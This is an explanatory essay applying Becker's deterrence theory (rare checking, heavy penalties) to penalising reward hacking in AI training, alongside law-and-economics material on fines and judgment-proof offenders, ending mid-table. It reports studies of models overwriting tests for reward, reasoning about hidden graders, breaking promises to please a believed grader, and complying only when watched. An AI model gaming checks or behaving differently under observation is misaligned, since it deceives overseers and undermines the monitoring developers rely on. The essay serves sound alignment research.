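# Severe Penalties with Rare Checking: Becker's Deterrence Argument, Its Limits, and AI Training

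## Expected penalties in law and in AI training

The economics of deterrence studies how penalties, and the chance of incurring them, affect people's choices. Its main subject is public enforcement, in which police, tax auditors and safety inspectors look for violations and impose fines or prison terms on the people they catch. In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) trace the field to Montesquieu, Beccaria and Bentham in the eighteenth century. After Bentham, economists mostly left it alone until 1968, when the American economist Gary Becker formalised the problem and also asked how hard the state should try to catch offenders, given that catching them costs money. His reasoning supports catching few offenders and punishing them heavily. In 2026, several groups of AI researchers applied the same reasoning to training AI models not to cheat when checking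 their work is expensive.

### The expected penalty

Suppose a factory owner can truck a load of waste to a licensed site or tip it into the river. Tipping saves $900 in trucking costs, which is the owner's *gain*, and does $1,000 of damage to the river, which is the *harm*. An inspector watches the river one night in four, so the *checking rate* (a) is 0.25. On those nights the inspector finds eight in ten cases of tipping, so the *recall* (d) is 0.8. The *probability of detection* (p) is the product of the two, 0.2. The *penalty* (F) is what a caught violator loses, here $5,000, and the *expected penalty* is p times F, or $1,000.

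In economics, a *risk-neutral* person cares only about the average outcome, not its spread. A risk-neutral owner expects that tipping a hundred loads would save $90,000 but lead to about twenty fines, costing $100,000, so the owner pays for the truck. If trucking cost $1,100 a load, the owner would tip. In general, a risk-neutral person offends when the gain exceeds pF.

That rule doesn't include the harm the act causes, but the harm matters to whoever sets the fine. Polinsky and Shavell credit Bentham with the formula F = h/p, where h is the harm. This fine makes the expected penalty equal to the harm, so people commit the act only when they gain more from it than the harm it does. An AI developer usually wants to prevent all cheating, so pF only has to be larger than the gain from cheating. F also depends on what the penalty includes. If the state took back the $900 as well as collecting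 the fine, a caught owner would lose $5,900. In AI training, the penalty is often mostly the loss of reward that the model would otherwise have received.

The rule depends only on the product of p and F. A fine of $5,000 with a probability of 0.2, one of $20,000 with a probability of 0.05 and one of $50,000 with a probability of 0.02 all have an expected penalty of $1,000, so the risk-neutral owner responds to them identically. All pairs with the same product form an *equal-expected-penalty line*.

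### How a model learns from scores

A language model is a network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. For any prompt, the weights determine how probable each possible output is, and researchers call this rule the model's *policy*. Reinforcement learning changes the policy by trial and scoring. One round goes roughly like this:

1. The model receives a task and makes several separate attempts at it, called *rollouts*.
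2. A scoring process gives each rollout a number, the reward. For a coding task it may simply run tests. For open-ended writing, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, it is often a second model that has learned from human preferences.
3. The training program compares each reward with a baseline, commonly the average of the group. The difference is the rollout's *advantage*.
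4. The program adjusts the weights so that outputs with a positive advantage become more probable and outputs with a negative one less so. Then the next round begins.

Algorithms differ in the third step. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) compares two common ones. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts from each rollout's reward. GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) describes how GRPO applies the resulting number to every token, or fragment of text, in the rollout. A good score therefore reinforces everything the model did in that rollout, including any cheating.

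*Reward hacking*, which means getting reward in training without doing the intended task, spreads this way. An example is overwriting the tests that a program is supposed to pass. A *monitor* is a person, program or model that inspects outputs for such misbehaviour. If it flags an output, a penalty can be deducted from the reward at the second step. The table below shows a made-up group of four rollouts on one coding task, with the plain group average as the baseline and a penalty of 2.

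| Rollout | Reward if nobody checks | Advantage | Reward if the monitor catches the cheat | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, solves the task | 1 | +0.5 | 1 | +1 |
| Overwrites the tests | 1 | +0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Honest, fails | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, fails | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Training strengthens unchecked cheating as much as an honest solution, and weakens cheating that is caught. Over many rounds, cheating earns 1 − 2p on average, while honest work that succeeds one time in three earns about 0.33, so cheating earns more when p is below one third. This is the factory owner's rule with a gain of two thirds and a penalty of 2, but here it describes how training changes the weights rather than what someone decides.

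The same arithmetic applies in an experiment from *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). Wong, Engels and Nanda trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a loophole that let it overwrite the tests. The reward was 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. In some runs, they simulated a monitor by randomly flipping some of the true labels, so that its mistakes had no pattern for the model to learn. With a monitor that was right 90% of the time and a penalty equal to the reward for passing the tests, the expected reward for cheating was 3.5 − 0.9 × 3, or 0.8. The expected reward for an honest attempt was about 1.25, allowing for honest solutions that the monitor wrongly flagged. The models' performance after training was consistent with comparisons of this kind. This is encouraging for the expected-penalty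 rule, although the monitor checked every rollout and made only random errors.

Other designs put the verdict into the reward in slightly different ways. *hacktrace* (2026) uses the form R − λψ, in which R is the task reward, ψ is the detector's score and λ is a weight chosen by the developer. Every rollout then loses reward in proportion to how suspicious it looks. In the mathematical model in *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026), the basic penalty only withholds a reward of 1 from cheating that the monitor detects. A developer can add a fine φ, so that a caught cheat loses 1 + φ, and F stands for this sum.

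Some developers choose not to penalise misbehaviour that a monitor flags, because the penalty might teach models to conceal it. Hochberg notes that OpenAI leaves the rewards of samples flagged by its misalignment monitors unchanged for this reason. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give the same reason for sometimes keeping a monitor out of the training signal in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*.

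### Foreseen and experienced penalties

A legal fine mostly influences people who never pay it, because they foresee the penalty and act to avoid it. The factory owner hears of the fine, estimates the chance of an inspection and complies by renting a truck. Polinsky and Shavell argue that when a rule punishes only those who fall below a set standard of behaviour, a strong enough threat leads everyone to meet the standard and, barring mistakes, the state never imposes the sanction.

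The training penalty in the table works differently, because the model does not have to be told about it or expect it. When a rollout is penalised, the training program adjusts the weights, which changes the model's behaviour. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, says that reward "chisels" patterns of thought into a network, and argues that a network shaped by reward need not want reward or even represent it. Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, says that training a model is less like giving a dog a biscuit for sitting than like asking a hundred dogs to sit and breeding only from those that do, without giving any of them a biscuit. The comparison exaggerates, since training adjusts a single network in small steps and does not choose among finished ones, but it separates the effect of a reward from the desire for one.

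So a training penalty that is never applied has no effect through this channel, however large it is. Wong and colleagues used 256 rollouts in each training step. If one in twenty of them cheated, a step would contain about thirteen cheats. With a detection probability of 0.2, two or three of those would be penalized. With a probability of 0.02, a penalty would occur about once in four steps, and for each cheat that training discouraged, it would reinforce forty-nine others. A legal threat can keep deterring people through long periods when nobody is fined, whereas training rewards cheating during such periods.

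The two channels can overlap, though. Turner allows that if a system is already thinking about reward when the reward arrives, training can strengthen those thoughts too. Something like this seems to have happened in OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, found that during a stretch of training before any safety training, the model reasoned more and more about how its tasks were graded and who might be watching. In one test the model had to give a review board a copy of answers it had submitted privately. While considering whether to change them, it wrote that there "might be some 'hidden evaluation' that compares answers and penalizes" the change. This is similar to a factory owner wondering about the inspector. But the model misbehaved in that test about as often at the end of this stretch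 as at the start, so its reasoning alone did not show that a possible penalty deterred it.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether such beliefs change behaviour. They took a late checkpoint of o3, a copy saved near the end of the same kind of training, and trained two versions of it further on invented documents. One version's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task over honesty, and the other's described the reverse. Each version was then given a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The version trained on documents about a grader that favours completion broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other. At an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

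No grader had rewarded or penalised either version for its choice about the promise. The versions differed because of their beliefs about what the grader preferred, and the effect of those beliefs was larger later in training. This is fairly strong evidence that foresight can act as a second channel alongside the first. It does not show that such a model weighs p against F as Becker's offender does, because the documents varied what the grader was said to prefer, not how often it checked or how large its penalties were. The checkpoints also had not gone through the safety training that a released model receives.

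### Whether an AI system can be deterred

An obvious objection to applying deterrence to AI is that a fine threatens something its target wants to keep, and present AI systems seem to have no such thing. DeBardeleben (2026) makes this argument in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* by comparing AI systems with human operators. A human operator who misuses authority knows beforehand that they may lose their job, reputation or liberty. An AI system has no career to protect, "and prison cannot deter it". It may correctly predict that an action will cause trouble, but the trouble falls on the people and organisations around it. DeBardeleben counts retraining a model after an incident as engineering feedback, not accountability.

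For a finished model at work this objection is largely right. If its weights no longer change, a deduction from its score after the fact teaches it nothing, and a threatened deduction matters only if the model has come to care about such things. During training the objection has much less force, because the experienced channel needs no stake. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply Becker's logic to training and are careful about the word. For them a model has an "incentive" towards a behaviour only in the sense that the training signal makes that behaviour more probable. They set up a game in which a solver writes answers and an auditor sometimes has them checked, and define the solver's deterrence margin as

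p × (r_A − r_M) − Ω.

Here p is the probability of an audit, r_A is the reward for an answer that passes the audit or is not audited, r_M is the lower reward for an answer that fails it, and Ω is how strongly the rest of training pushes the solver towards misbehaving. When the margin is positive, training pushes the solver towards honest answers. Replacing Ω with the gain and r_A − r_M with F turns this condition into pF > gain, the condition under which the factory owner stops tipping.

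The reply also does not require knowing what AI systems want. Some researchers expect training to produce models that pursue reward for its own sake, others expect models with a collection of habits, and others expect models with almost any long-term goal. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) point out in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that, on each view, the model's motivations would produce behaviour that scores well in training. If a penalty changes what scores well, it changes what training favours on any of these views.

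Developers could instead try to make ordinary deterrence work by giving AI systems something to lose. DeBardeleben grants that future systems could develop a lasting interest in staying in operation, but doubts that anyone should build it in, since such a system might resist shutdown or hide its faults. An experiment in *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this worry. The researchers implanted in a model a reason to value its own continued operation, and it learned to follow the rules mainly when it believed someone was watching.

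### Severity and frequency

Checks are costly in training as they are in law. Developers usually train against a *proxy reward*, a cheap score that stands in for a more trustworthy and more expensive one, the *gold reward*. The gold reward might come from a careful human reviewer or a stronger model, and applying it to every rollout can be too expensive. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, built this choice into a training set-up modelled on tax audits. Each rollout faces an audit with a fixed probability. If no audit comes, it keeps its proxy reward. If one comes, it receives

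gold reward − F × (excess − tolerance),

where the excess is the amount by which the proxy reward overstates the gold one, and the fine applies only when the excess is above the tolerance. They set the tolerance at a level that nine in ten outputs stayed within before reinforcement learning began. An audit thus does two things, since it corrects the score and may also impose a fine. With the set-up in place they could lower the audit rate and raise F together, moving along an equal-expected-penalty line.

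By assumption, every point on such a line deters the factory owner equally, so the state may as well choose the one with the fewest inspectors. The points differ for a model in training. A penalty of 5 that lands on one cheat in five gives it many mild corrections, while a penalty of 50 that lands on one in fifty gives it a few severe ones, with long runs of rewarded cheating in between. If the two had the same effect, developers could replace most of their checks with heavier penalties.

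## Becker's case for the highest penalty and the fewest checks

Writers on law knew long before Becker that a severe penalty can make up for a small chance of incurring it. Bentham made this a rule in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He held that a punishment must outweigh the profit of the offence, or people will offend anyway. Because the profit is usually certain and the punishment is not, he added that punishment must increase "in proportion as it falls short in point of certainty". He also ruled out punishing more than his other rules require.

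The Italian jurist Beccaria, in *Of Crimes and Punishments*, proposed a similar rule but preferred certainty to severity. He thought a punishment was sufficient once its harm to the offender exceeded the expected gain from the crime, allowing for the certainty of punishment, and he called any further severity tyrannical. He also believed that a mild punishment people cannot escape impresses them more than a severe one they hope to avoid.

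Neither rule determines how much the state should spend on catching people. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Becker (1992) traced his interest in crime to a drive to Columbia University in the 1960s. He was late to examine a student and had to choose between paying for a car park and parking illegally on the street. He weighed the chance and size of a fine against the price of the car park, chose the street, and did not get a ticket. As he walked to the examination room, it occurred to him that the city authorities had probably made a calculation of their own.

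### The social cost of crime

Becker's *Crime and Punishment*, which appeared in 1968 and again in a 1974 collection, works out what the authorities should do. Becker asked how many offences a society should permit and how many offenders it should leave unpunished. His answer was whatever numbers make the total loss from crime as small as possible. He wrote that loss as

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpFO.

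Here O is the number of offences, p is the probability of detection (Becker uses the probability of conviction) and F is the penalty. Offences fall when either p or F rises, so the state determines O by choosing p and F.

The first term, D(O), is the net damage: the harm to victims minus the gain to offenders. When the factory owner saves $900 by dumping waste that does $1,000 of damage, the net damage is $100. Subtracting the gain is controversial. Stigler asked in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970, reprinted in 1974) what evidence shows that society places any positive value on a criminal's gain from murder, rape or arson.

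The second term, C(p, O), is the cost of catching and convicting offenders. It rises with p, because a higher probability takes more police, inspectors and courts, and with O, because more offences mean more cases. Becker reports that American governments spent over $3 billion on police and courts in 1965. For seven major felonies, the spending averaged about $500 per reported offence and $2,000 per arrest.

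The third term, bpFO, is the social cost of punishment. Out of O offences, pO end in conviction, and each conviction costs the offender F. The coefficient b converts the offender's loss into society's loss. A $5,000 fine transfers money from the offender to someone else, so society loses only the expense of collecting it, and b is about zero. Nobody receives the earnings and freedom that a prisoner loses, and other people must pay for guards and buildings. If a prison term is as bad for the offender as losing $5,000 and costs taxpayers another $2,000, society loses $7,000 and b is 1.4. Becker puts b above one for imprisonment and probation, and close to one for torture, which hurts the offender at little cost to anyone else. The low b of fines is one of his main reasons for recommending them wherever offenders can pay.

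### Replacing checks with severity

Suppose that offenders are risk neutral, so that only the product pF affects how many offences they commit. The state now halves p and doubles F. The effects on the loss are:

1. The expected penalty pF is the same as before, so the same people offend and O does not change.
2. Because O does not change, the net damage D(O) does not change either.
3. The state punishes half as many people and each loses twice as much, so bpFO stays the same.
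4. The state needs fewer police and courts, so C(p, O) falls.

The total loss is therefore smaller. The same argument applies from any starting point, so the state can halve p and double F again, and save money again. Becker concluded, "The loss would be minimized, therefore, by lowering p arbitrarily close to zero". F would rise until pF produced the number of offences society is willing to accept.

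The word "arbitrarily" matters because p cannot reach zero. If p were zero, pF would be zero for any finite F, and the penalty would deter no one. So if F has no upper limit, there is no best pair of p and F, because raising F and lowering p further would always deter as well at a lower cost.

The factory owner's choice shows how large the savings can be. If one unit is $1,000, the owner gains 0.9 by tipping a load. The table below uses the same three pairs of p and F as before, which Wang and colleagues also used in their training experiment. Suppose that owners dispose of 10,000 loads a year, that having an inspector watch one load costs $40, and that inspectors notice 80% of the tipping they watch.

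| p | F | pF | Average result of tipping | Loads watched | Yearly cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 | 2,500 | $100,000 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1 | 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 | 625 | $25,000 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 1 | 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 | 250 | $10,000 |

A risk-neutral owner doesn't tip in any of the three cases, but the state spends a tenth as much in the last row as in the first. With a fine of $1 million and a probability of one in a thousand, the state would spend about $500 a year.

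The fines cost nothing in this example because nobody pays them. But suppose another 100 loads are so expensive to truck that their owners tip them anyway. In the first row, about 20 of those loads lead to fines of $5,000, and in the last row, about two lead to fines of $50,000. The total is $100,000 either way, so the punishment term does not change along the line.

Current research on auditing still uses this step. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study an agency that pays people according to what they report about themselves, such as their savings when they apply for a benefit. The agency audits some of the reports and penalises false ones. Das and colleagues prove that a higher penalty never leaves the agency or society worse off, as long as the agency adjusts its audits. If the penalty doubles, the agency can halve the audit probability. Applicants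 then have the same reasons to lie or tell the truth, the agency expects the same revenue from penalties, and it pays for fewer audits.

In one example, an applicant can raise a payment from 1 to 2 by lying, and the penalty for a detected lie is 4. Lying stops being worthwhile once the probability of an audit exceeds one quarter. With a penalty of 8, any probability above one eighth would be enough. Where several stable patterns of reporting are possible, the proof assumes the one that is worst for the agency, rather than assuming that applicants cooperate.

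### Offenders who like risk

Becker derived the extreme result for offenders who are risk neutral or *risk averse* (averse to uncertainty), a condition that accounts of his argument often leave out. Risk aversion strengthens the case, because a risk-averse person fears a 2% chance of losing $50,000 more than a 20% chance of losing $5,000. Moving down the table then reduces offences as well as the cost of checks.

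For people who like risk, Becker found that the best values of p and F are generally both moderate. The reason appears in the two equations that come from setting the derivatives of L with respect to F and p to zero:

D′ + C′ = −bpF(1 − 1/ε_F)

D′ + C′ + C_p/O_p = −bpF(1 − 1/ε_p)

D′ is the net damage that one more offence adds, and C′ is the enforcement cost it adds. C_p is the cost of a small rise in p, and O_p is the resulting change in offences, which is negative. The elasticities ε_F and ε_p are the percentage falls in offences when F or p, respectively, rises by 1%.

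Since C_p is positive and O_p is negative, the left side of the second equation is smaller than the left side of the first. If b is positive, the right sides can differ in the same way only if ε_p is larger than ε_F, which means that offences must respond more to the probability of punishment than to its size. Risk-neutral people respond equally to both, so no pair of values satisfies both equations, and the state does best by pushing p towards zero. Risk-seekers respond more to p. If the state checks them less often, it has to raise F more than proportionally to keep offences constant, so pF rises and the cost of punishment rises with it. Eventually this added cost can outweigh the savings on police.

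That reasoning depends on punishment being costly to society. With fines, b is about zero, so the right sides of both equations vanish and the equations conflict, whatever people's attitude to risk. Becker says that with fines the best probability is again close to zero. A taste for risk therefore preserves the case for frequent checking when the punishment is prison, but not when it is a fine that costs society nothing, as long as a large enough fine still deters.

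Becker thought that real offenders were, on balance, risk-seekers. Early statistical studies of seven American felonies had found that offences usually responded more to the probability of conviction than to sentence length. He took this as a sign that actual policy roughly matched his equations. He used the extreme case mainly to explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries had punished convicted criminals severely while catching few of them, not to recommend that American police catch almost nobody. Employing fewer policemen and judges visibly saves money, and if sentences rise to compensate, there is no obvious drawback.

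Becker agreed with Bentham that when the state can't change the chance of conviction, a lower chance calls for a heavier penalty. But when the state can choose both, they often move together, because a more harmful offence justifies both spending more to catch offenders and punishing them more. American figures for 1960 fit this pattern. About 58% of known murders led to a guilty verdict, compared with 14% of car thefts. Murderers in state prisons served about ten years on average before their first release, compared with under two for car thieves.

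Becker mentioned another reason to keep p above zero, which applies even when offenders are risk-averse. A society may dislike a system in which a few offenders suffer enormously while most suffer nothing. He measured this inequality by the standard deviation of the penalty divided by its average, which equals √((1 − p)/p). This ratio is 2, about 4.4 and 7 for the three pairs in the table, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. If people count such inequality as a loss, checks have a benefit that the original three terms leave out.

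### A fine equal to everything the offender owns

Stigler restated the argument in 1970. He wrote that a higher fine seems to increase deterrence without using more resources, and that seizing all of an offender's property may not cost much more than collecting a moderate fine. He did not endorse the conclusion, mainly because someone who already faces the maximum penalty for a small offence has no reason to avoid a larger offence.

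The usual modern version caps the fine at the offender's wealth. Polinsky and Shavell prove that when people are risk neutral and the state chooses both the fine and the probability, the optimal fine takes everything the offender owns. If it took less, the state could raise the fine and cut enforcement spending so that pF stayed constant. The same people would offend and the state would save money, so the original fine was not optimal. For factory owners with $50,000 each, the last row of the table is the cheapest on the line, and for owners with $20,000 each, it is the middle row.

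Becker set no limit on fines, and Polinsky and Shavell note that much of his analysis assumes fines below the maximum. They credit the stronger conclusion, that the best fine is the maximum, to two 1979 works, one by Carr-Hill and Stern and the other their own. They also note that many scholars have found this conclusion unrealistic and have looked for reasons why the best fine might be lower.

Some of those reasons come from a closer look at enforcement costs. Polinsky and Shavell (1990), in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, consider a state that cannot choose a separate probability for every offence, because one patrol or one test of a lake's water may reveal violations of very different seriousness. Given the probability p, the best fine for an act that does harm h is then

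F = h/p + k,

where k is what it costs to impose the fine. If a polluter does $10,000 of harm, the chance of detection is 50% and imposing a fine costs $3,000, the best fine is $23,000. Only the more harmful acts call for the whole of the offender's wealth. The best fine is lower still if large fines are harder to collect, for example because people hide their assets. Both points weaken the claim that severity is free, though neither removes the saving from doing fewer checks.

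### Why some harmful offences should remain

Polinsky and Shavell show that even when the fine is as high as possible, the state should let some people commit offences that do more harm than good, because the last few checks needed to deter them would cost more than the benefit they bring.

Suppose 1,000 factory owners each have $20,000 in wealth and one load of waste to dispose of. Tipping a load does $1,000 of damage. The owners' savings from tipping are spread evenly between $0 and $2,000, and each percentage point of detection probability costs the state $10,000. If the fine is $20,000 and the detection probability p is 0.05, the expected fine is $1,000, which equals the harm, so owners tip only if they save more than the damage they do.

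Now the state lowers p to 0.045, which reduces the expected fine to $900. The 50 owners who would save between $900 and $1,000 begin to tip. Each does $1,000 of damage but saves about $950, so the net loss is about $50 per owner, or $2,500 in total. The state saves $5,000. Lowering p again, to 0.04, would lead 50 more owners to tip, each saving only about $850. The net loss from them would be $7,500, more than the additional $5,000 the state would save, so the best probability in this example is 0.045.

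The general condition has the same form. If w is the offender's wealth, e is what the state spends on enforcement and Z is the number of people whose gain is below the expected fine, then at the optimum

(h − pw) × dZ/de = 1.

The left side is what society gains when one more dollar of enforcement deters a few more people, and the right side is the dollar spent. If the expected fine pw equaled the harm h, the left side would be zero and could not equal the right, so pw has to be below h.

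This result depends heavily on counting the offenders' savings as a benefit to society. If Stigler is right that some gains should not count, each of the 50 owners who begin to tip costs society the full $1,000. The first cut in p would lose $50,000 to save $5,000. In this example the state should raise p to 0.1, where the expected fine of $2,000 deters everyone. Polinsky and Shavell agree that leaving out the gains makes greater and possibly complete deterrence desirable. The same reasoning applies to an AI developer who wants to prevent all cheating.

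*The Basic Mathematics of Gary Becker's Crime and Punishment*, a set of Amherst College course notes, concludes from Becker's equations that some under-deterrence is optimal when sanctions are costly. For prison, Polinsky and Shavell find that the best policy can deter either too little or too much. A longer sentence costs more for each person who serves it, but it also deters some people whom the state would otherwise have imprisoned.

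### The assumptions behind the argument

The case for very rare checks and very heavy penalties relies on these assumptions:

- Offenders can pay penalties many times larger than what they gain.
- A heavy penalty costs no more to impose, relative to its size, than a light one.
- People choose only between complying and offending, not between a minor offence and a worse one.
- Checks never lead to penalties for people who complied.
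- People are risk neutral or risk averse, or the penalty is a fine that costs society nothing.
- People know p and F, and do not have to learn them by being caught.
- The authority carries out the checks it has announced and imposes the full penalty each time it finds a violation.
- A heavier penalty does not lower p, for instance by giving offenders more reason to hide what they do.
- Any other motives people have for complying stay just as strong when checks become rare.
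- Society does not mind that a few offenders lose everything while most lose nothing.

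## Limits on what an offender can be made to pay

Offenders cannot pay more than they own. Someone with $5,000 loses $5,000 whether the fine is $50,000 or $5 million, so the larger fine does not deter them any more than the smaller one. Offenders' wealth therefore limits how far heavier fines can replace frequent checking.

### The lowest probability that still deters

Let W be the most an offender can lose and g the gain from the offence. Since F can't exceed W, the expected penalty can't exceed pW, and deterring a risk-neutral person requires

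p ≥ g/W.

The same floor applies wherever something limits F, including in training algorithms that cap how much one rollout can count.

The table below shows the floor for factory owners who save $900 by tipping a load. As before, there are 10,000 loads a year, watching one costs $40, and inspectors notice 80% of the tipping among the loads they watch.

| Owner's wealth | Lowest p that deters | Share of loads watched | Yearly cost of checks |
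|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0.018 | 2.25% | $9,000 |
| $20,000 | 0.045 | 5.6% | $22,500 |
| $5,000 | 0.18 | 22.5% | $90,000 |
| $1,125 | 0.8 | 100% | $400,000 |
| $1,000 | 0.9 | impossible | – |

No fine can deter the owner in the last row unless recall improves, because inspectors who watch every load still miss one case in five. The minimum p is lower if the state can also seize the gain, since a caught owner then loses W + g and the condition becomes p ≥ g/(W + g). For the owner with $1,000, that minimum is 0.47. But the gain isn't always there to seize, as in Polinsky and Shavell's example of someone who takes food from a cabin in the wilderness and eats it.

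Inspectors on a riverbank usually can't watch poor owners more often than rich ones. If half the owners have $50,000 and half have $5,000, checks costing $9,000 a year deter the richer half but not the poorer. Deterring everyone costs ten times as much. *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1984) analyses this case, with two wealth groups and a single probability of being caught. It proves that the best fine takes everything from the poorer group and still deters them too little. The richer group should pay more, though not necessarily all they have. If the probability is 0.15 and the harm is $1,000, poor owners face an expected fine of only $750. A fine of about $6,700 makes the expected fine for rich owners equal to the harm. Taking their whole $50,000 would also deter owners for whom trucking the waste away costs far more than the damage.

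### The judgment-proof problem

The limit also matters for accidents, where a person who unintentionally caused harm has to compensate the victim. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied *judgment-proof* people, whose assets are too small to pay what they owe. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000.

Let x be what a person spends on precautions, q(x) the chance of an accident, h the harm and y the person's assets. The best level of precaution for society minimises

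x + q(x)h,

but when y is less than h, the person minimises x + q(x)y. Each reduction in risk is worth less to that person than to society, so they take too little care. Suppose a $2,000 safety device cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10% to 5%. It prevents $5,000 of expected harm, but it saves the person with $30,000 only $1,500, so they don't buy it.

Judgment-proof people also take up too many risky activities. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the company can lose no more than its assets. Judgment-proof people also have little reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought full coverage, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. Shavell proves that a risk-neutral judgment-proof person never buys insurance at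 a fair price, and that a risk-averse one buys it only if their assets are above a certain level.

The problem is smaller under a negligence rule, which makes people pay only if they took less than due care. If due care includes the safety device, the person with $30,000 can spend $2,000 and owe nothing, or skip the device and face an expected loss of $3,000, so they buy it. In this example, the negligence rule gives anyone with more than $20,000 a reason to buy the device, whereas strict liability, under which people pay for every accident they cause, requires $40,000. However, the negligence rule doesn't discourage the activity itself, since careful people pay for none of the harm.

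If a person goes bankrupt after an accident, the money they spent on precautions would otherwise have gone to the victims. This makes care cheaper for people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause, and partly offsets their weak incentive to take it, though Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that the effect is weaker when accidents are unlikely. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, cites studies of environmental liability that found strong signs of this weak incentive, and one that found better outcomes where the law made insurance compulsory.

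### Remedies and their weaknesses

Compulsory insurance makes people pay in advance for harm they couldn't afford to pay for afterwards. Shavell considers someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, their expected liability is $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, they pay a premium of $5,000, which is closer to the expected harm of $10,000. If the insurer can see their precautions and adjusts the premium accordingly, cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves them $500, compared with $100 without insurance.

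If the insurer can't see the precautions, insurance instead weakens the incentive to take them. The premium stays the same however careful the person is, so someone with full cover has no financial reason to take care. An electricity company with $200 million in assets and a $1 billion policy might skip safety inspections and staff training that it would have paid for if its own money were at risk.

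A simpler rule lets people take part in an activity only if they have enough assets. This doesn't weaken anyone's incentives, but it excludes some people who should take part. For example, a chemical plant might be able to cause millions of dollars in losses while its expected losses are only $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude firms that could easily pay for the expected harm, so Shavell finds that the best requirement is always lower than the possible harm. Firms can sometimes raise capital to meet a requirement, but some can shield their assets from liability.

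The law can instead extend liability to a lender, a parent company or a main contractor, so that more wealth is at stake. This works well when the other party can observe how careful the injurer is and insist on more care. Otherwise, a lender may charge more for its loans, which leaves the borrower with less to lose. Research that Shavell reviews found that companies exposed to this extended liability may reduce their own capital.

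Safety regulation doesn't depend on whether an offender can pay, because it requires precautions before any harm occurs. But it works well only if the regulator knows which precautions are needed, and a firm that follows the rules doesn't pay for any harm it still causes. Regulation also requires inspecting conduct, an expense that heavy penalties were supposed to save.

### When the money runs out

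Prison increases the most that an offender can lose. If the longest available sentence is as bad for the offender as losing M dollars, the lowest probability that deters falls to g/(W + M). If an owner with $1,000 regards a year in prison as equal to losing $60,000, a probability of 0.015 is enough to deter tipping. That is lower than the probability needed to deter the owner with $50,000 who faces only a fine. Courts' reluctance to impose harsh sentences for small offences would raise the required probability again.

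Each prison sentence is expensive, though, so Polinsky and Shavell argue that the state should use prison only after taking all of the offender's wealth. The reasoning is the same as for the maximum fine. If the offender had any money left, the state could raise the fine and shorten the sentence, deterring the same people at less cost.

Suppose a month in prison is as bad for the offender as losing $5,000 and costs taxpayers another $2,000. The state wants to impose a sanction as bad as losing $20,000 on someone who owns $5,000. Four months in prison would cost society $28,000, counting the offender's loss. A $5,000 fine and three months in prison would deter equally well and cost society $21,000, since the fine only transfers money to the state.

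Since prison is costly even when fines are used first, the state may do best to leave some harmful offences undeterred. Suppose an expected prison sanction of $800 already deters most people from an offence that does $1,000 of harm. Among those who still offend, ten gain $850 each and 200 gain $3,000 each. Raising the expected sanction to $900 would deter the ten. For each of them, society would avoid $150 in net harm and $1,120 in expected prison costs, or $12,700 in total. But the other 200 would serve longer sentences, at an extra cost of $140 each, or $28,000 in total, so it's cheaper to let the ten offend. With only 50 people in the second group, the extra cost would be $7,000 and the longer sentence would be worthwhile.

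### Maximum fines for AI developers

A company can't go to prison, so laws on AI developers rely mainly on fines. In the United States, statutes cap these fines below what large developers could pay. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act allows a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (New York State Senate, *Section 1427*). California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). Both laws penalize large developers that fail to publish required documents, report a safety incident or follow their own safety framework. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, both define a large developer as one with over $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The firm also notes that New York's limits were $10 million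 and $30 million before legislators amended the act.

The EU's limit on fines rises with a company's revenue. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, providers of general-purpose AI models can face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Trout reports that OpenAI projected revenue of $13 billion for 2025, and 3% of that is $390 million.

Suppose a developer skips a test that its own framework requires and gains by releasing a model sooner. The table shows the lowest probability of detection at which the expected fine would offset gains of different sizes, if every detected violation led to the maximum fine.

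| Law | Maximum fine | Gain of $500,000 | Gain of $10 million | Gain of $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, or RAISE Act (first violation) | $1 million | 0.5 | impossible | impossible |
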